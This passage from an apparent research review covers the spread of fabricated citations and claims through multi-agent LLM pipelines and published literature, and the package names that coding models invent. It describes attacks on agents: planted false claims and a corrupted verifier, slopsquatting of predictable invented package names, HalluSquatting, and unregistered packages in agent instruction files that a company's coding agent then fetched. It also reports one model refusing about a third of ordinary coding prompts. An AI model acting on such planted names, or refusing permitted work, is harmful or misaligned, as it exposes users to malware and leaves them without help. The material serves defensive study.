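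When the researchers left detection on but removed the blocking, the final product was clean in only 3.1% of runs, against 2.2% with no defence. An existing guard called AGrail, which accepts or rejects whole messages, kept the claim out 79% of the time but produced a usable and clean result only 11% of the time, because it often stopped the work along with the error.

### Trust between agents

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) uses a different model, in which the chance that one agent adopts another's claim rises with the source's confidence and its influence in the network, and falls with the disagreement between the two agents. The formula does not include whether the claim is true, so a true claim can spread better only if agents state it more confidently or already partly agree with it.

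In the experiment, six agents running on three models answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading their neighbours' answers after each round. Without an attack, errors did not grow. The error rate in the last round was 0.94 times the rate in the first according to one table, and 1.00 times according to another. When one agent planted false claims, errors grew by a factor of 1.28. They grew most, by a factor of 1.45, when a corrupted verifier approved false claims. These results are evidence that sabotage makes errors grow, not that groups of agents magnify their ordinary errors.

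Under attack, the error grew more when agents had more contact with each other. The growth factor was 1.18 when the agents were arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours, 1.37 when every agent read every other, and 1.45 in a network with a few well-connected hubs. It also rose with the number of agents, from 1.18 with three to 1.61 with twelve. This would be expected if agents took repetition for confirmation, but also if they merely had more chances to copy.

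One comparison might have separated these explanations. Jamshidi ran one attack with a single agent and another in which two agents made matching false claims. If agreement is persuasive, the pair should have done more damage, but errors grew by a factor of only 1.12. However, the pair also planted about a fifth fewer claims than the single agent. So it remains plausible that agents mistake agreement for confirmation, but neither study isolates this effect.

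Jamshidi's defence gives less weight to agents that have made many errors, temporarily excludes the worst ones, and sends claims to an outside verifier. Together these measures lowered the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Verification was the most effective single measure, lowering the share to 8.9% on its own. The benefit disappeared when the verifier got 30% of its decisions wrong, with the share back at 11.9%. Confidence was a poor guide to which agents to trust, because GPT-5.3 made the most errors of the three models but had about the same confidence as the most accurate one.

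There is reason for some caution about the exact figures. One table lists Qwen2.5-7B, but the description of the experiment names Qwen3.8-Max, a far larger model. Jamshidi also calculates a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. Errors should die out if it is below 1, but it was 0.86 for the ring, where errors grew by 18%. New errors in each round might explain the growth, but then the number doesn't show whether a group of agents is safe.

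### The few tests on references themselves

Very few experiments have followed references from one output to the next. In *Citation Drift*, Seetha Ram (2025) followed them within conversations. Each of four Llama models from Meta received twelve paragraphs citing well-known papers. Over five turns, the model had to summarise the paragraph, explain how the papers supported it, adapt it for a graduate student, simplify it for a twelve-year-old, and add three related papers. Each request included a format for the references. The experiment had 48 conversations and 240 turns in total, although Seetha Ram describes it as 240 conversations.

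The main measure, stability, is the number of citations that appear in both of two consecutive turns, divided by the number that appear in either. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.481, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.057, and the other two models scored zero. The share of fabricated citations ranged from 29% to 86%. If citations were this unstable at every hand-off in a pipeline, hardly any would arrive intact.

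There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The last turn asks for new papers, so even a model that kept three citations and added three would score only 0.5 there. A score of exactly zero means that no citation stayed the same between any two turns, which is hard to believe for such famous papers. The citation extractor accepted several formats, so it may have counted "Devlin et al. (2019)" and the full title of the same paper as two different citations. Seetha Ram also counts any citation with an error as fabricated, and lists live DOI lookup as future work, so some of the real papers that models added may have been counted as fabricated.

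The figures are also inconsistent. Seetha Ram defines a drift rate that should equal one minus the stability. For Maverick this would be 0.519, but the table gives 0.197, and the other three models have similar gaps. At most, the study suggests that weaker models garble references when they rewrite a text several times. It doesn't provide a rate, and it doesn't test hand-offs between agents, because a single model had the whole conversation in its context each time.

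The codeword test by Xie and colleagues is in some ways closer to what happens to an identifier. The codeword looked like "ABC-1234" between two markers, and an agent counted as infected only if its output reproduced every character exactly. By the last round, the codeword had reached an average of 92% of agents in the pipeline, 98% where all agents read each other's output, and 100% where they were connected through a central agent. So models can copy a meaningless string accurately through several hand-offs. However, the test was short, and each group had only one string to pass on. An agent condensing a report with forty DOIs has more to mix up and more reason to leave some out.

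### An identifier that is copied, altered or dropped

The decline in detection that Singh and Pawar measured doesn't apply to an invented DOI that every agent copies exactly, because a lookup works equally well at any stage. A shared DOI also makes repetition easier to handle. If four agents word the same false claim differently but all cite one DOI, a program can match the DOIs and count them as a single source.

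Agreement on an identifier can be useful evidence that it is real if the agents worked separately. Xu and colleagues found that when a prompt is repeated, real titles recur but invented ones mostly don't. Two agents are therefore unlikely to invent the same DOI independently. If an invented DOI appears in two outputs, one agent has probably copied the other, or both have read the same bad page. This reasoning is unreliable for package names, because models may invent the same name repeatedly.

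Altering an identifier is worse than altering a number. Singh and Pawar's gates treated numbers within 2% of each other as equal, so $71 billion still matched $71.2 billion, but a DOI with one wrong digit is a different DOI. However, a program can easily detect the change at a hand-off by comparing the identifiers in an agent's input with those in its output. If one appears only in the output, and none of the agent's tools returned it, the agent has either garbled an identifier or made one up. This check needs no database, but it can't detect an invented DOI that was already in the input.

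Omission is probably the most serious of the three, because it leaves the claim without anything to look up. There is no good measurement of how often it happens. Suppose a DOI has a 90% chance of staying attached to its claim at each hand-off. Of the claims that survive three hand-offs, 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would still have their DOI, so a lookup at the end could check at most 73% of them. If DOIs disappeared as often as the altered numbers did in Singh and Pawar's pipeline without checks, the limit would be about 63%.

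Developers can avoid much of this by keeping identifiers out of the prose. If agents pass each claim with its DOI in a separate field, ordinary software can copy the DOI and no model has to reproduce it. Singh and Pawar mention, but did not test, structured hand-offs of this kind as an alternative to their gates.

### Where to put the checks

The best time for a first lookup is right after an agent finds the references, when all the identifiers are still there and no other work depends on them. In the clinic's case, rejecting the DOI at that point would have prevented the calculation of 620 appointments. A lookup at the end could find the same bad DOI, but somebody would have to work out which of the later figures depended on it.

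Xie and colleagues present only weak evidence that late corrections are harder. They measured how many rounds of contaminated messages had built up before a correction, and found 1.0 when they intervened at the second step and 3.9 at the sixth. But a later correction will nearly always have more contaminated messages before it, and this measure doesn't show whether the agents also resist it more.

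An early lookup can't catch references that later agents add or garble, so the final output needs one too. Looking up unchanged references again between those two points is mostly a waste, as the overlap between Singh and Pawar's three gates suggests. Comparing the lists of identifiers at each hand-off would take less work and catch different faults.

In groups with a central agent, that agent's messages should be checked before the other agents read them. The middle setting of Xie and colleagues' defence verifies uncertain claims only when they come from central agents. It did nearly as well as verifying all uncertain claims and used about half as much text per successful task. The reduction was negligible in LangGraph, where the central agent handles most of the traffic. Singh and Pawar also recommend checking anything an agent is about to save to long-term memory, since agents may read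 it in any later task.

A check has to be able to remove the errors it finds. Neither Singh and Pawar's final check nor Xie and colleagues' detector without blocking could do this, and neither made a noticeable difference. A system can often repair a corrupted reference from the real record, but a fabricated one has no correct version, so the system has to search for other support or delete the claim and everything calculated from it. It is usually better to do this claim by claim than to reject a forty-page report over one bad DOI, which would repeat AGrail's mistake.

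## Fabricated references in published papers that agents later read

An invented reference can also reach an agent through the scientific literature. A model makes up a paper, an author cites it, a journal publishes the citation, and a database lists the invented paper. Another author or a search agent then finds it there and may take it for real. Researchers have measured the early steps of this route fairly well, but they have only a few cases of the last step, in which somebody finds the invented paper and cites it again.

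### From a chatbot's suggestion to a published paper

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a rare case in which an author explained how a false reference got into a paper. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac got an alert that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of his 2021 preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), but the citation gave the journal as *Nature* and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that the authors had added it inadvertently while drafting. The journal corrected it two months after Cabanac reported it. This corrupted reference was discovered because it named a real person, who received an alert.

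Many authors and reviewers don't check references carefully before publication. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't inspect references thoroughly. The survey had only 94 valid responses, but larger studies of published papers also suggest that references often go unchecked.

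In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many nonexistent references get past two kinds of screening. The first is moderation at arXiv, the main preprint site for physics, mathematics and computer science. They compared posted papers with 30,981 rejected ones and estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent references in submissions end up on the site. arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably stopped most of the rest by rejecting poor manuscripts for other reasons.

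The second is journal review. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references to their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The share that journals miss may be lower, because the sample contains only preprints that were later published and leaves out any that journals turned down because of their references. Naddaf and Quill quote a political science editor who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month over fake references. They also report that Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checks, flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published work, although the two groups may not come from the same journals. Journals may therefore stop many invented references by rejecting whole papers, while seldom removing them from the papers they accept.

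### How Zhao and colleagues estimated the total

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science preprints) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). They looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic works and to re-extract garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

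Some references that fail all these searches are real, such as those to articles in small journals that no database covers. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label any single reference as fabricated. They took the share of unmatched references in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the normal level of error, and attributed any later increase to language models. They estimated the number of fabricated references in a month by multiplying the increase in that share by the month's total number of references.

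| Source | Increase in unmatched share by August 2025 (percentage points) | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27 | 8,140 |

Their total for 2025 is 146,932, but the data end in August. They estimated the last four months by fitting an exponential growth curve to the earlier months. Even without further growth, four months at August's level would add about 51,000, so at least a third of the total is projected.

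The method would overestimate fabrication if unmatched references had increased for another reason, such as databases being slow to list the newest papers. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had eight students search by hand for 100 unmatched references from each source. The share that didn't exist was roughly what the method predicted. Subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, with a moderate correlation of 0.44.

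The method also misses some false references. A real title with invented authors passes, because the researchers compared only titles. An invented title also passes if Google Scholar has it in at least three records, since the researchers took that as a sign that the work exists. This rule avoids many false alarms about obscure works, but it excludes from the estimate the invented references that other authors have copied most.

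### Why the audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published a second large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covering open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they used each reference's identifier to retrieve a record and compared it with the citation. If the two didn't match, they searched four databases for the cited work and classed the reference as fabricated if none had it.

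Among 97.1 million references they found 4,046 fabricated ones, in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The figure was one in 458 for 2025, and by early 2026 (up to mid-February) it had reached one in 277. The team put the precision of its system at 91%, so around 360 of the 4,046 may be real works. (The figure of 4,406 in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) seems to be a slip.)

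Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz's team found there in just over three years. The main reason for the difference is probably that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to each article it lists. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), this excluded about 28.5 million of 125.6 million references.

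An invented paper has no such number. The audit can include it only if its citation carries another article's number, either because the model supplied one or because a publisher's software attached the nearest match. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suspects that publishers' software often does this. Most invented references are therefore probably among the 28.5 million that the team excluded. The excluded references average about 760,000 a month, so if roughly 1% of them were invented in mid-2025, they would account for the whole gap. I know of no measurement of that rate, and Topaz's team did not estimate what share of all fabrications its system finds.

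A smaller check by Naddaf and Quill also suggests that the *Lancet* figures are too low for the literature as a whole. Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and *Nature*'s news team checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the publications screened, or seven times the *Lancet* rate for that year, although the screening covered all subjects, not only biomedicine. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million publications from 2025 would be affected.

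Counts for computer science conferences vary as well, partly because researchers count different things. Xu and colleagues looked for untraceable titles, confirmed each by hand, and found them in 1.61% of 2025 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also counts real titles with largely wrong author lists. It reports at least two likely hallucinated references in about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at USENIX Security. Faulty software can also greatly inflate such counts. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier estimate that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers were untraceable, after a recheck found 13 fabricated references among 9,012.

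So the *Lancet* total is best taken as a minimum for one narrow group of references, and Zhao and colleagues' total as a rough estimate for a much wider one. Both teams found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024 and that affected papers typically contain only a few false references. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had one or two, so an agent can't avoid the problem by ignoring papers that look bad.

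### How an invented paper gets a database entry

Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that when Google Scholar can't match a reference to any paper it holds, it often creates an entry from the reference itself, marked "[CITATION]", and counts how often other papers cite it. These entries are useful for real works that exist only in print, but an invented paper can also get one, with a title, authors and a citation count. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which many academic search tools rely on, don't appear to create such entries.

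Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references that appear in Google Scholar only because some paper cites them has risen steeply since 2024. They interpret this as a sign that invented references are becoming part of the databases people use for checking. That seems right, but the rise doesn't show that a second paper has repeated any of these references. The measure includes titles mentioned only once, and the researchers acknowledge that Google Scholar may create an entry from the same paper that introduced the false reference.

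Databases recorded nonexistent authors and papers long before language models. *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* describes O. Uplavici, a scientist who never existed. Careless authors cited Uplavici, and a major American index of medical and veterinary zoology then listed the name and added the title "Dr."

### Copying from other people's reference lists

Once a reference to an invented paper is in print, it can spread if authors copy it without looking for the original. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how often references are copied this way. A 1973 physics paper had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two people who each read the original are unlikely to make the same mistake, so the researchers concluded that most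 of the repeats came from copying.

If D is the number of different misprints and T the total number, then at least T − D people copied somebody else's. Giving the rest the benefit of the doubt, the share who consulted the original is at most about

D / T = 45 / 196 = 0.23

Simkin and Roychowdhury then built a model in which each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites it, and either consults the original or copies the reference. They estimated that about 20% of citing authors had read the original, based on two versions of the model that gave 22% and 17%. They counted anyone who consulted the paper or a reliable database as having read it.

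The argument has two weak points. The first is that Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of repeating a misprint in a four-digit page number by accident at one in 10,000. If only one digit is wrong, there are just 36 possibilities (four positions with nine wrong digits each), so some of the repeats could be coincidences, though chance is still a poor explanation for 78 identical misprints. The second is that people who copy misprints may be more careless than the other 4,100 or so who cited the paper correctly, and some of the copiers may have read the paper too.

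Simkin and Roychowdhury discuss two other estimates in *Theory of citing* (2011). A study by Broadus put the share of copied citations at 23%, and one by Hoerman and Nowicke implies 86% but is based on seven papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury think Broadus's figure is too low because it assumes that everyone copied from one particular book. Even at 23%, copying would be common enough to spread an invented reference. However, all these studies concern well-known works that appear in many reference lists, whereas an invented paper usually starts in only one.

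A high citation count doesn't prove that authors copied from one another. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) investigated a made-up article, "The art of writing a scientific article", which had 398 citations in the database Web of Science. The publisher Elsevier had invented it to show authors how to format a reference. It was also in the template for conference papers, and many authors apparently forgot to delete it. By the time of *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), the count had passed 500. Harzing and Kroonenberg could open 12 of the 20 most cited papers that listed it, and eight of those cited it to support a statement on an unrelated subject. A numbering error may have put it there, but no editor or reviewer removed it.

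### Whether invented papers come back

Tay describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, so people may have started the error before ChatGPT existed, but their journals are so poor that the dates may be wrong. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it searched the web, answered that the paper was real and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found a social media post about it by the supposed authors.

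This was one informal test, but other agents could easily make the same mistake. A web search for a title returns pages that contain it, and for an invented paper, those are mostly pages that cite the paper. As more people cite it, a search returns more pages that seem to confirm it exists. An agent is less likely to be fooled if it looks for the paper's own page or its database record.

In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz describes a paper from the *Lancet* audit in which 18 of 30 references were fake. Topaz says that other papers already cite "some of those citations", which also appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care. The release gives no count or example. Xu and colleagues also saw errors spread from one paper to another. It seems safe to say that people do cite invented references again, but nobody has established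 how often.

Search tools built for academic work appear much safer than a general web search. Tay later checked 100 references from two of them, Consensus and Undermind, and found no fabricated ones. Such tools use ordinary software to match each citation to a database record, so an invented paper can get through only if the database contains it. This doesn't protect an agent that copies a reference from a real paper's reference list. An agent could do that with any of the affected papers, and I have found no study of how often it happens.

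Zhao and colleagues also warn of a training loop, in which new models learn invented references from the papers they train on, but they did not test this. Tay doubts that the loop matters much, because any one invented reference is a tiny part of the training data. Tay is probably right, since models recall heavily cited works best, and only a few authors will have cited a typical invented paper.

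### arXiv's sanctions

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced penalties for authors who post unchecked AI output. According to the announcement, quoted by 404 Media, the penalties apply only if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a model wrote, such as hallucinated references. Those authors cannot submit to arXiv for a year. After that, arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

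arXiv describes this as enforcement of existing rules, and its *Code of Conduct* already allows suspensions. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, gave CERN Courier (2026) a slightly milder account in July. Authors can apply for reinstatement after the year, and whether they need peer-reviewed papers first depends on the offence. Typically, three such papers are enough to lift the restriction. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and through complaints from readers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, but in a collaboration of thousands it would leave the group to identify whoever posted the paper.

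The policy should work best against references to work that plainly doesn't exist, particularly when a paper has several. A single garbled reference is harder to judge because people also make such errors, and failing to find a cited paper doesn't prove that a model invented it. Experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson says detection tools soon go out of date, as AI changes and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

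Requiring peer review after a ban is a weak safeguard against further false references, because reviewers at NeurIPS and elsewhere have missed many of them. arXiv also accounts for only about a quarter of the fabricated references in Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025, while PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds. Journals have been slow to deal with those. When Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, so an agent that opened one would have found the false references still there, with no warning.

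## How often coding models invent package names

Models released in late 2025 and early 2026 invent about 4–5% of the packages they mention when they write code from memory, about the same rate as the best models of 2024. For security, the average rate matters less than whether the same invented names recur, because anyone who can predict an invented name can register it first.

### How an invented name becomes a real package

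The command `pip install <name>` fetches a package and its dependencies from PyPI, and `npm install <name>` does the same from npm. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

An invented package name becomes real once somebody registers it. Deliberately registering such names is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

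Some names aren't available. PyPI prohibits certain names, and npm lets an organisation own a prefix, such as @ember, that outsiders can't publish under. Other names already belong to an unrelated package. In September 2026, Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of inventions, and found all four on PyPI (*Slopsquatting*, 2026). One was "tabula", which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package for that is "tabula-py", while "tabula" formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012. An agent that installs "tabula" gets the wrong software without an error message.

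### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large measurement of how often coding models invent package names. The study gave 16 models about 19,200 Python tasks each, and gave 14 of them the same number of JavaScript tasks, which produced 576,000 code samples. Half of the tasks were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

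The researchers took package names from any install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed, and which would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's January 2024 list of packages. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 19.7% were invented, and these included 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models.

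Few of the invented Python names were simple misspellings. Only 13% were within two characters of a real package name, and nearly half differed from the closest one by six characters or more. About 9% were real JavaScript packages that the model had suggested for Python.

The researchers' prompt probably raised the rates. When they gave a model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, they required the reply to begin with a package name. Many short programs need no packages, but the model had to name one anyway. The GhostCite test of scholarly references had a similar flaw, because it required a fixed number of references.

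### Five models from 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave each of five newer models the same 39,969 prompts once and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov extracted names from install commands and import statements and checked them against the live registries in November. A name counted as invented if no package had that name when the model wrote its answer, even if somebody registered it later.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name |
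|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. About 3.1% of its other answers contained an invented name.

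On average, these models are level with the best commercial models of 2024, as Churilov concludes, but rates have improved in JavaScript and not in Python. In JavaScript, the newer models range from 1.7% to 2.9%, against 4.0% to 8.7% for OpenAI's three models in 2024. In Python, they range from 4.4% to 6.0%, against 3.6% to 5.8%. The 2024 record that Churilov cites, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, covers only Python. These comparisons with 2024 are rough, because Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked models for lists of packages, while Churilov took the names from code.

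Churilov also reports that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared. The only open model in the new test was DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than the open models of 2024, so small open models may still do much worse. None of the five models could look packages up, and an agent that can search the registry while it works should invent fewer package names.

All five models had 104 invented package names in common, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in the study but made up 42% of the mentions (2,699 of 6,363). They appeared an average of 26 times each, compared with fewer than two for the other names.

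About half of the 104 names are one character away from a registered package. Four of the JavaScript names begin with @ember, so outsiders can't register them. The security company Socket judged the other 12 to be available. Nobody has published how many of the 88 Python names are available, because PyPI's security team assessed only an earlier version of the list.

Churilov suggests that models share these errors because they learn from the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name. Models may also extend a naming pattern too far. For example, the modules of Ember, a JavaScript framework, exist only inside its main package, but models try to install them as separate packages.

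### How correct code can look invented

Versions 1–3 of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%, and a list of 127 shared names. The largest error was treating the import names of real packages as package names. The name in a Python import statement need not match the package's name on PyPI. For example, a program loads the image library OpenCV with "import cv2", but the package is called "opencv-python". A checker that searches PyPI for "cv2" and finds nothing will count correct code as an invention.

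Suppose a model mentions 100 packages, of which four are invented and one is a correct import of this kind. The true rate is 4%, but the checker reports 5%, which is a quarter too high. In Churilov's data, the corrections removed 1,592 of the 7,955 mentions counted as invented. Of the removed mentions, 906 were import names of real packages, and most of the rest were names that no registry would accept or packages that already existed.

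The error distorted the list of shared names more than the full list of invented names. Good models write the same correct import statement, so an import name that differs from its package name tends to appear in every model's results and look like a shared invention. Import names made up 26 of the 121 Python names (21%) that the old method put on the shared list, but under 3% of all the Python names it had counted as invented.

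Some mismatches probably remain, because the correction covers only about 1,157 common import names. They affect only Python, so its rates in the table may still be slightly too high. Spracklen and colleagues avoided import statements because of such mismatches.

An import name can still cause trouble if it ends up in an install command. When a program stops because it can't find "cv2", an agent may well try to install a package called "cv2" and get whatever someone has uploaded under that name. Churilov therefore kept an import name in the count if any model tried to install it.

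Modules that come with a programming language can cause a similar error, since they need no package. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), failing to exclude them raised the average Python hallucination rate of eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov checked for such modules and found none. Spracklen and colleagues counted every name missing from the registry's list as a hallucination, so their rates may include some of these modules.

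### Why a recurring name is worse

Suppose models A and B each answer the same programming question 50 times, and each invents a package name in 40 of its answers, a rate of 80%. Model A makes up a new name every time, while model B always gives the same one. If somebody registers one of A's names, it will match at most about one in 50 later answers. B's name will match about 40 in 50, and anyone can discover it by asking the question a few times.

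A group of agents has a further problem. Suppose three agents answer the question separately, and the developer installs any package that at least two of them suggest. If all three run on model B, the probability that they approve the invented name is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. With model A, even if each of its 40 names has a 2% chance of coming up again, two agents will agree on an invented name only about 5% of the time. A vote works well against one-off inventions and badly against recurring ones.

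Coding models seem to repeat some invented package names but not others when given the same prompt again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 Python prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%, with few cases in between.

The temperature settings may explain part of this split. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and in their main experiment the researchers set it to 0.7 for writing code but 0.01 for listing packages. At 0.01, a model gives nearly the same reply every time. If they kept these settings for the repeats, an agent running at a normal temperature would probably repeat the same invented names less often.

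It is less clear how often different models invent the same name. In the 2024 data, 81% of the invented names came from only one model. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, measured an overlap of 6% between two GPT models and 11% between two Llama models, but under 1% across all four. Churilov found much more overlap, with any two of the five models sharing 17–34% of the names that either one invented. However, Churilov compared names across all the prompts, so the figures don't show how often two models would invent the same name for the same task.

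Switching to a larger model from the same family may not help much. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 85 tasks on which Llama 3.1 8B kept suggesting suspect packages, and the larger model failed on 71. They attribute this to the models' shared training, which is plausible, but they did not test a model from another family. Many of the tasks were designed to provoke invented package names.

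Some evidence suggests that people install packages whose names models repeatedly invent. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes a test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models often told users to install "huggingface-cli". Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those downloads probably had nothing to do with models, since a real command has the same name and people could have guessed it, and automated programs download many new packages to copy or scan them.

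About six months after Churilov's test, people had registered 25 of the study's 2,282 names, or 1.1%. At least one of these packages contained malware, but researchers and defenders also reserve names, so the others may be harmless. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, but people registered only one of them, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The study was too small to detect less than a roughly tenfold increase in the registration rate. Previously used names are also a risk, because the models suggested at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

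### How the prompt changes the rate

When Li and Gao gave GPT-4o-mini ordinary programming questions, it invented 8.4% of the Python packages it suggested. When they asked it directly for a package and a code example, the rate rose to 37.1%. Unlike an ordinary question, a direct request makes the model name a package. This could matter in a pipeline where one agent lists packages for another to install.

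Raj and Sahu tested a wider range of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a developer's own computer. They wrote 300 Python prompts in 18 groups. A detector checked every package in the answer, and if it flagged one, the model got another try. In routine groups such as data engineering, 0–10% of prompts still had a flagged name after the second try. In groups meant to provoke invented names, for instance by asking for the newest and most capable library, 40–73% did. These are shares of prompts, so they aren't comparable with Churilov's shares of package mentions. Each group had only 5 to 30 prompts.

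The detector made the same kind of mistake as Churilov's early versions. Of its 179 flags, 90 were for packages that exist on PyPI but looked suspicious, and at least 54 of those were for the import names of well-known packages. The most common was "pil", the name programs use to import the image package Pillow. The detector took names from import statements, so many of these flags were probably for correct code. The difference between routine and provocative prompts is probably real, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

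Surprisingly, putting a fake package name in the prompt was not especially effective at getting the model to invent packages. In ten of the prompts, the researchers named a package they had made up. The model used the exact name once, gave a similar suspect name three times, and chose real packages the other six times.

The rate of invented names also varies with the source of the prompts. In Churilov's test, models invented 2.3–3.1% of the packages they named for Stack Overflow questions and 4.8–5.4% for prompts written by a model. In the 2024 test by Spracklen and colleagues, nearly every model did worse on the Stack Overflow questions, probably because the models had to name a package even though many forum questions don't need one.

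A prompt can also lower the rate. Li and Gao asked GPT-4o-mini whether each package in its answer existed, then had it rewrite the code using only the packages it had confirmed. Invented packages fell from 146 of 1,925 to 57 of 1,569, even though the model was answering from memory. Telling it to leave out packages that can't be found made little difference. Spracklen and colleagues got a larger reduction, from 16.1% to 2.7%, by retraining a DeepSeek model on answers without invented packages, but the model's success rate on a coding test fell from 51% to 25%.

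### Links, plugins and accounts

Models also invent other software components, some of which need no install command. A content-delivery network is a group of servers that supplies files to websites. Some of these networks serve files from any npm package, so a web page can load a package through a link that contains its name. If the name is invented, the link fails until somebody registers the package. After that, every visitor's browser may run that person's code. Li and Gao found between 24 and 200 invented npm packages in such links, depending on the model. A tool that checks only install commands would miss them.

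Li and Gao also found that 2–3% of the web domains in the code were unclaimed or had expired, and that 6–18% of the GitHub accounts did not exist. The results were worst for plugins that automatically build and test software on GitHub, 70–96% of which could not be found. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, so newer models may well do better.

The problem persists. In July 2026, *HalluSquatting* described how models invent the names of code repositories that outsiders can then register. Kovacs (2026) reported in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers had used this technique to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

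An unclaimed name can also come from documentation. Some websites now publish text files with instructions for agents on how to use their products, and researchers found that some of these files referred to packages nobody had registered. After they registered one such name, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026).

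## How an invented package name spread through agent instructions, and how installation can be blocked

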